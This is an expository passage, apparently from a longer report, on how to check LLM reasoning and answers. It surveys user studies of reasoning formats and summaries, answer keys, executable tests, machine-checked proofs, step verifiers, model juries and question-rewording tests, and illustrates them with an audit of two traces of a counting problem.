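A display of reasoning can be useful for helping people decide whether to accept an answer, or for helping them find mistakes in the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether people can find mistakes, using 50 students and six formats for showing reasoning. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for each format in response to a different prompt, rather than by summarizing a hidden trace, and the results averaged about four steps.

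The researchers started with 140 problems and kept the 27 on which all six formats gave the right answer. They planted a single error in some of the texts, such as a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem. Each student saw one problem in all six formats, in random order and with errors in some, and tried to identify any faulty step.

| Format | Voted most helpful | Found the planted error | False alarms on correct text | Would rely on it, from 1 to 5 |
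|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 4.04 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 3.52 |
| A template from similar problems | 14% | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 3.54 |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3.32 |
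| A majority vote of five attempts | 0% | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 3.37 |

The remaining 10 per cent of students saw no difference between the formats or weren't sure.

Students most often chose the plan as the most helpful format overall, but they were much better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text (21 of 22, compared with 12 of 21 for the plan). The counts are small and the paper reports no significance tests. The difference in finding errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms between these formats comes from only three responses.

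The percentages for finding errors leave out students who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. With those students included, the error was found in 21 of 24 faulty plain texts and 12 of 24 faulty plans. In every format, students sensed that something was wrong in 92 to 96 per cent of faulty texts, so the format mainly affected whether they could say where the problem was.

Students' preferences sometimes matched their performance. They most often named the series of smaller questions as the format that made errors easiest to locate, and they found 90.5 per cent of the errors in it. Lim and colleagues emphasise that this format also had the highest rate of false alarms, but again the difference is only a few responses.

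They also warn that people trusted their preferred formats without wanting to verify them, but the evidence for this is thin. On a scale where 1 meant "I would definitely verify it" and 3 meant "I am not sure", the average was 2.64 for the plan and 2.44 for plain text, so students leaned towards verifying both. Students gave these ratings and the reliance ratings for a different problem from the one with planted errors. The ratings therefore measure how much students felt they trusted the texts and can't show whether they trusted the right ones.

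The study matters for summaries because it shows that rearranging the reasoning can make an error harder to locate. A student who reads trace B as plain steps can point to 33 + 20 − 6 as the calculation that doesn't fit the question. A summary such as "counts the multiples, corrects for overlap, checks, answers" omits that calculation, so a student could at best feel that something was missing.

### Where the studies agree and differ

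All three studies found that people's impressions were a poor guide to how well they judged the reasoning or the answers. Summaries raised trust but not scores. Summaries that seemed helpful made people more likely to accept answers, but didn't make their judgements more accurate. The most popular format was one of the worst for locating errors.

The *ReTrace* study of interactive diagrams is weak evidence for the same conclusion. The diagrams helped the 18 participants understand the model's strategy, but did not help them judge whether its answer was correct. Participants judged the answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw trace, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with the two diagrams. The questions were easy, so there was almost no room for improvement.

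The studies found different effects from showing the full reasoning. People with full traces scored worst in Fernandes and colleagues' study but were among the best at judging answers in Palod and colleagues' study, and plain step-by-step text was the best format for finding errors in Lim and colleagues' study. However, participants in the first study had to solve problems themselves, and a long trace may have distracted them or replaced their own thinking. Participants in the other two only had to judge work that someone else had done.

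The effort of checking may also explain some of the difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. A four-step text with one planted error is easy to check, but reading a long trace about a logic problem may take longer than solving the problem. A summary takes little effort to read, but it doesn't make the answer easier to check if it leaves out the steps where mistakes occur.

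The comparison by Fernandes and colleagues is the best evidence on summaries because it had about 190 people in each group and used OpenAI's own summaries. It found a small rise in felt trust but no improvement in performance or discrimination. The figures from Palod and colleagues are compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or some harm. Their summaries came from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, so current commercial summaries might do better or might only be more persuasive.

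None of the studies gave people both summaries and full traces of the same reasoning from a current leading model. Fernandes and colleagues recommend a follow-up that keeps the model fixed and compares its full traces with summaries of those traces. Such a study should also measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, since a rise in overall acceptance could mean that people accept more right answers or more wrong ones.

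### Asking readers to reason first

Fernandes and colleagues propose a different use for the time before an answer appears. The interface could ask people "What do you think?" and have them describe their approach or give a tentative answer, which they could then compare with the model's reasoning.

Some participants already worked this way. In the summary group, 28.6 per cent said they formed their own answer and then compared it with the model's, while 27.5 per cent mainly took their answers from the chatbot. In the full-trace group, the figures were 20.8 and 35.3 per cent. People who choose to think first may already be more careful or more able, so even if they did better, that wouldn't prove that making everyone do it would help.

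Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people stop and think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Earlier research found that they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so a company that judged its interface by user satisfaction might remove them.

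Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

Design details probably matter. The button in the full-trace group was meant to encourage people to form a tentative answer before they saw the model's, but that group had the lowest scores. The button hid only the final answer, so people could read the model's entire reasoning without committing to an answer of their own. A stricter design would ask people for their answer before showing any of the model's text. Palod and colleagues did this only with participants who said they knew the answer immediately, so the high accuracy of some of those participants could come from their knowledge, from committing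 first, or from both.

Making people reason first helps most when they tend to make different mistakes from the model. In the counting problem, a reader who first tests the formula on the numbers from 1 to 15, as described earlier, will have good reason to doubt a summary that ends in 47. But the words "but not both" are easy to overlook, and a reader who also overlooks them will get 47, see the same answer in the summary and become more confident in it. That reader would probably reject 41, the correct answer.

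## Evidence for the steps and the answer that does not come from a summary

A reader who makes the same mistake as the model will find its summary convincing. Catching the mistake takes evidence that is independent of both, and the kind of evidence depends on the claim. For a claim about the numbers from 1 to 100, it could be a program that checks each one.

| Claim | Evidence that tests it | What stays open |
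|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the summary reports the trace | A comparison with the full trace, covering the facts and the connections between them | Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer |
| Faithfulness: the trace reflects what produced the answer | Experiments that add a hint, alter the trace or rerun the model from each step | Influences that nobody thought to test |
| Quality: the reasoning is good | A check of each step against its premises and the question | Whether the model relied on those steps |
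| Correctness: the answer is right | A reliable answer key, an executable test, a machine-checked proof or expert grading | How the model reached the answer |
| Effort: the model did a lot of work | The provider's token count | Whether the work was useful |
| Trust: the answer deserves reliance | The model's accuracy on similar questions, plus any check of this answer | Whether readers will accept right answers and reject wrong ones |

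Only the fidelity test involves the summary, and users of closed models can't run it. They can often check the answer, which doesn't require access to the trace.

### Answer keys

Checking a model's response against an answer key is quick, but the program that does the checking can misread the response. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, found this fault in their own grading program. It accepted a response if the right answer appeared anywhere in the text, so a response containing 25 could count as right when the answer was 5. This inflated the models' scores until the researchers corrected it.

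The answer key can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, using solutions from the experts who contributed the problems. To simplify grading, the researchers converted answers that were formulas into numbers. For example, one problem asked how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, would turn into light inside a solid. The researchers specified the axion's mass, speed and other quantities so that the answer became a pair of numbers that a model couldn't easily guess.

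GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each case. An automated analysis also found two problems that left a convention unspecified, so the answer key now allows for the different conventions the agents chose.

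The better the model, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5 per cent of 1,000 questions, and the model's wrong answers never match the key's. If the model gets 980 questions right, 49 of those answers would be marked wrong because of errors in the key, along with the 20 that are actually wrong, so key errors account for 71 per cent of the apparent mistakes. If the model gets 500 right, key errors account for only 5 per cent.

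People have a reason to recheck an answer when it disagrees with the key, but not when it agrees. If the person who wrote the key for the counting problem had also overlooked "but not both", trace B's wrong answer of 47 would be marked correct.

Such errors also affect comparisons between models. Nwadike and colleagues cite audits in which correcting answer keys changed models' scores and even their rankings. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade physics tests. They found broken evaluations and models that scored close to the maximum on leading tests.

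Even a perfect answer key covers only the final answer. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest model got more than 95 per cent right, but the researchers also found right answers whose reasoning did not support them. The paper calls this unfaithfulness, but it is also bad reasoning, whether or not the text shows how the model reached the answer. *PHYRD* (2026), another test of theoretical physics, warns that a number that matches the key doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid.

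### Executable tests

An executable test runs a program and compares the result with the expected one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude models old versions of software that contained 21 known bugs. A model passed if it submitted an input that made the faulty and repaired versions produce different results. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by reviewing the code, and 20 when Anthropic also told it which rule the software was supposed to follow.

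A pass shows that the input triggers the bug. Anthropic assumed it also showed that the model had reasoned correctly about the broken rule. But a model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, so it might occasionally succeed by luck. This was probably rare, because fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, found none of the bugs when the model had to work out the rules for itself.

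Tests also cover only the inputs that someone tries. Suppose a programmer turns trace B's formula into a function that accepts any upper limit. The function would pass every test with a limit below 15 and first fail at 15, the smallest positive integer divisible by both 3 and 5.

### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every input within stated limits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, which are precise statements of what the software must do, and wrote proofs that the software met them.

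The specifications cover 239 entry points, where a test feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. One flaw Claude found during the work appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so ordinary testing could easily have missed it.

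*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines. A separate program called Rocq checked them, according to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина. Nobody has to read the proofs or Claude's reasoning, because a proof checker accepts a line only if it follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, regardless of whether the model found the proof by insight, trial and error or memory.

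The same approach works in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and expressed "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

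A correct proof doesn't always help people understand why the result is true. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press that the computer was much pickier than he was, but that he did not yet understand the proof. A good summary could help him understand it, but he wouldn't need one to establish that the hypothesis is true.

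Proof checkers verify a proof, but they don't check whether the theorem matches the original problem. If the problem asks how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both, a checker would still accept a valid proof that 47 are divisible by 3 or 5, which answers a different question.

People therefore still have to read the specification. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human work in an experiment with cryptographic software went into the statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. Checking them for a full cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, though this was still much easier than verifying every argument by hand. For a well-known theorem, a program can do part of the checking. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that when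 Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of the theorem, a program compared the statement with the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

A specification can also be correct but too narrow. An image-decoding library could produce the wrong picture without crashing, and Anthropic's proofs would still hold. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a simulated RISC-V processor running a simulated version of Linux. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

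Finally, the checker and the software around it can have bugs. Mereja mentions a Lean bug that, in the summer of 2026, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of integers. Programmers have written several versions of Lean's core checker in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a Claude agent ran a verified file-compression program more than 105 million times. It found no memory flaws in the verified code, but found one in the Lean software that runs the code and another bug in an unverified part of the program.

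### Expert grading

Experts can assess an argument that nobody has translated into a formal language, and they can notice when it answers the wrong question. First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics, relies on people to assess models' proofs. Close reading can find important mistakes. Reviewers of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem discovered a gap that took a year to repair.

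Few people can do this work for the hardest problems. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. The errors in the experts' solutions also show that specialists make mistakes in their own fields. A grader who compares a response with an expert's solution without working through the problem independently may repeat the expert's mistake.

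### Checking each step

Any of these methods can show that 47 is wrong without showing where trace B went wrong. A step verifier takes the question and the steps b₁, …, bₙ, checks whether each step follows from what came before, and returns the number of the first incorrect step, or −1 if it finds none.

On the counting problem, a good verifier would return 6 for trace A, where the model takes 47 as the count, and 7 for trace B, where it gives 47 as the answer. Trace A has the earlier error, although it reaches the right answer, so the verifier also has to report that the model retracts the error in step 7. A verifier that checked each step only against the previous ones, and not against the question, might return −1 (no error) for trace B, because all the arithmetic is right.

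*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible error isn't always where the mistake began. At step 5 of trace B, the model chooses a formula for a different question, but the calculation looks correct on its own. The mistake becomes visible only when the model presents the result as its answer. A verifier that looks for suspicious steps one at a time will tend to find where an error surfaces, but someone trying to repair the reasoning needs to know where it started.

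Some verifiers translate the trace into a more formal structure before they check it. *VeryTrace* (2026) does this, then tests the structure and constraints of each step. On school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7 per cent of incorrect reasoning and rejected 11.4 per cent of correct reasoning. The number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps, so long traces can require a lot of computation. The system also has to record reasoning that doesn't fit the formal structure as a broad "deduce" step, which leaves much of the detail unchecked.

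A proof assistant such as Lean is the strictest kind of step verifier, but it checks the formal proof, not the trace. Suppose a model translates trace B into Lean and states the problem correctly. The proof that the answer is 47 will fail, and the model may then repair it and prove that the answer is 41. The new proof would be valid, but it wouldn't make trace B sound. To grade the original trace, an evaluator would need a record of every change made during translation.

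### Models as judges

Most traces are in ordinary language, so researchers often ask another model to find the errors. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested this on 200 solutions to advanced competition mathematics problems in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. They scored the judges on balanced F1, which combines the share of wrong steps a judge catches with the share of correct steps it leaves unflagged:

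balanced F1 = 2 × caught × cleared / (caught + cleared)

GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus caught only 62.5 per cent of the wrong steps. That figure and its overall score imply that it accepted about 90 per cent of the correct ones.

A judge that clears 90 per cent of correct steps is less reliable over a whole trace. If false alarms are independent, a trace with ten correct steps has a 65 per cent chance of at least one. Errors are also unusually common in the test, at about 42 per cent of all steps. If only one step in 20 were wrong, about three-quarters of the steps that such a judge flagged would be correct.

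Several judges can evaluate a trace better than one. Wang and colleagues had three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b examine each trace separately, then combined their findings either by having a judge merge them or by letting the copies debate. This jury scored up to 12 points higher than Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, at 8 to 16 per cent of the cost of Opus, but would still be slightly behind GPT-5.4.

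These scores measure whether a judge flags the right step, so a judge could score well even if its explanation is wrong. There is some evidence that the explanations are useful. The researchers had a model retry 877 competition solutions that the jury had flagged. It got 71.2 per cent right when given only the locations of the suspected errors, and 76.2 per cent when also given an explanation of each error and a rating of its severity.

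Newer models appear to locate errors fairly reliably. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for mistakes in traces that had led to wrong answers, without seeing the right answers. GPT-6.1 Sol confirmed 42 of a sample of 48 errors that Astra had flagged, and accepted Astra's proposed correction for 33 of those 42. These figures don't show how many errors Astra missed, because the sample contained only steps it had flagged. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

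*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) scores judges separately on whether they detect that an agent's run has failed and whether they find the step where it first went wrong, because these are different tasks. A judge that always reported failure could do well at detecting failed runs and still be useless for repairing them.

Features unrelated to validity may also bias a judge. The stated answer, for example, influenced the detectors that Zollicoffer and colleagues tested. Those detectors compare several attempts, but a judge that reads a single trace could make the same mistake. If it recognises 41 as right, it may rate the earlier steps too highly. An evaluator can test for this in the same way, by replacing 41 with 47 and checking whether the judge's verdict on those steps changes.

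Fluent writing may also bias judges. Their verdicts should not change when a trace is rewritten clumsily or a bad one is polished, as long as the content stays the same. Judges can also be too lenient, as the jury was in Li and colleagues' study of security flaws. Wang and colleagues try to make judgements easier to check by requiring each judge to name the faulty step, quote it and avoid criticism that could apply equally to another problem.

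### Changing the question

A model can answer correctly because it remembers the question or relies on a phrase that happens to lead to the right answer. Evaluators can test for this by rewording the question, which should leave the answer the same, or by changing a condition the answer depends on, which should produce a different answer.

Şenol and colleagues include rewording in a set of six measures, each running from 0 to 1. They tested seven models on 975 questions covering arithmetic, academic subjects, common sense and artificial problems.

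| Measure | What it assesses | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the answer matches the key | Phi-2, 0.426 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.783 |
| Consistency | How often answers agree across three runs | Phi-2, 0.490 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.781 |
| Robustness | How often the model stays right when the question is reworded | Phi-2, 0.609 | DeepSeek-V3, 0.927 |
| Local coherence | How rarely a sentence contradicts the one before it | DeepSeek-V3, 0.759 | Phi-2, 0.860 |
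| Efficiency | Right answers with few tokens | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.328 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.643 |
| Stability | How similar the traces are across three runs | Phi-2, 0.823 | GPT-4o mini, 0.930 |

To measure robustness, a program makes three versions of each question. It replaces a word with a synonym, changes the order of the clauses, and translates the question into French and back. If C is the set of questions the model originally got right, and rᵢ is the number of new versions of question i that it gets right, then

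robustness = (1/|C|) × Σᵢ∈C (rᵢ / 3)

The measure leaves out questions the model got wrong at first, so Trace B would not count. Otherwise, a model could score well by repeating the same wrong answer.

DeepSeek-V3's score of 0.927 implies a failure rate of 7.3 per cent, but rewording probably didn't cause all of those failures. Cases where the program couldn't produce a new version also counted as failures. DeepSeek-V3's answers to the same question agreed in only 74 per cent of comparisons between runs, so some of its failures would probably have occurred with the original wording. A clearer test would compare the reworded questions with fresh attempts at the originals.

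The coherence results are a reason not to judge reasoning by its surface. A small model scores coherence by checking neighbouring sentences for contradictions, so a response with only one sentence automatically scores 1. Phi-2 had the highest coherence and the lowest accuracy. Across the 28 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between coherence and correctness was −0.083, which was not statistically significant. Trace B would probably score 1, since no step contradicts the one before it. Trace A could score 8/9, because at step 7 the model rejects the 47 it has just accepted.

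Rewording also can't show whether a model responds to the conditions that matter. Nwadike and colleagues cite work that replaces a fixed set of maths questions with many controlled variants, which makes a memorised answer less useful. For the counting problem, an evaluator could delete "but not both" and see whether the answer changes from 41 to 47. A model that answers 47 both times is not applying the condition.

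Some problems in *TheoPhysEval* test this because the experts adapted them from published research. One adapted a calculation from a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the paper and reused its five-dimensional formulas. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It didn't make this mistake when it had no web access. In such cases, the summary "found the relevant paper and applied its method" could be accurate and still make the reasoning sound better than it was.

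Questions that a model has not seen before can also help show whether it reasoned its way to an answer. Anthropic checked whether models already knew about the 21 software bugs by asking about them without providing the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that, so success on the older bugs is weaker evidence that a model found them by reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 reviewed the code and found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

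### Tasks with no answer key

Many useful tasks have no answer that someone can look up or compute. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist has to build a theory and choose a worthwhile question before there is a calculation to check. In their experience, AI agents asked to propose new problems focus too much on details that people might find uninteresting, a flaw that checking answers against a numerical key could not have revealed.

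Step checks matter more when nobody can test the conclusion directly. Suppose a model advises a town to replace a bridge. An engineer can inspect the bridge, an accountant can check the costs, and anyone can check whether a cited traffic survey contains the figures the model gives. If the cost estimate is wrong, the recommendation loses some of its support, even though there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

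But valid steps don't guarantee good advice. The model may have left out a cheaper repair, or given too much weight to traffic and too little to safety. Subject experts can look for missing options and explain which disagreements depend on facts and which on priorities. Like other readers, they should ideally form their own view before seeing the model's answer.

If two experts each miss a serious flaw 30 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 9 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent if the second simply follows the first. The jury of models that Wang and colleagues designed also relies on independence, since each model records its findings before it sees the others'.

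Asking one model several times isn't an adequate substitute for consulting several experts. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers agreed in 64.7 per cent of comparisons between runs, but only 43.2 per cent of its answers were right. A model can repeat the same mistake every time. Experts can share assumptions too, so it helps to choose people with different training. If they still disagree after checking the facts, a user should treat the answer as contested, even if the model's summary sounds confident.

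### An audit of traces A and B

The counting problem has a definite answer, so an auditor can combine all these kinds of evidence. The table shows what each kind would reveal about the two traces.

| Evidence | Trace A (answers 41) | Trace B (answers 47) |
|---|---|---|
| The one-line summary | The model counted multiples, corrected for overlap and checked | The same |
| A check of each step | Step 6 wrongly accepts 47, step 7 withdraws it, and steps 8 and 9 support 41 | The arithmetic is right, but no step excludes the multiples of 15 |
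| An exhaustive count | 41 is right | 47 is wrong |
| What remains unknown | Whether step 7 led the model to 41 | Why the model didn't apply "but not both" |

Checking the steps shows why the answers differ. It also supports trace A's general method. To count the numbers divisible by exactly one of two integers, one can add the number of multiples of each and subtract twice the number of multiples they share. An auditor who understands this can apply it to other limits and divisors.

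For the exhaustive count, a program checks every integer from 1 to 100 and counts those divisible by either 3 or 5 but not both. There are 27 numbers divisible by 3 but not 5, and 14 divisible by 5 but not 3, which makes 41. This settles the answer without using the traces or their summaries.

The auditor still has to translate the question into code correctly. In most programming languages, "or" includes cases where both conditions are true, so a carelessly written program would return 47 and appear to confirm trace B. The auditor should write the program from the original question, ideally before seeing either trace, and test it by hand on a few numbers to check that it counts 3 and 5 but not 15.

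None of this shows how the model reached its answer. For trace A, rerunning the model from each step could help show whether step 7 changed the answer or only justified it. In trace B, the model may have overlooked the condition, misunderstood it or recalled a formula from a similar question. Asking the question with and without "but not both" would show whether the model usually responds to the condition, but not necessarily why it failed to this time.
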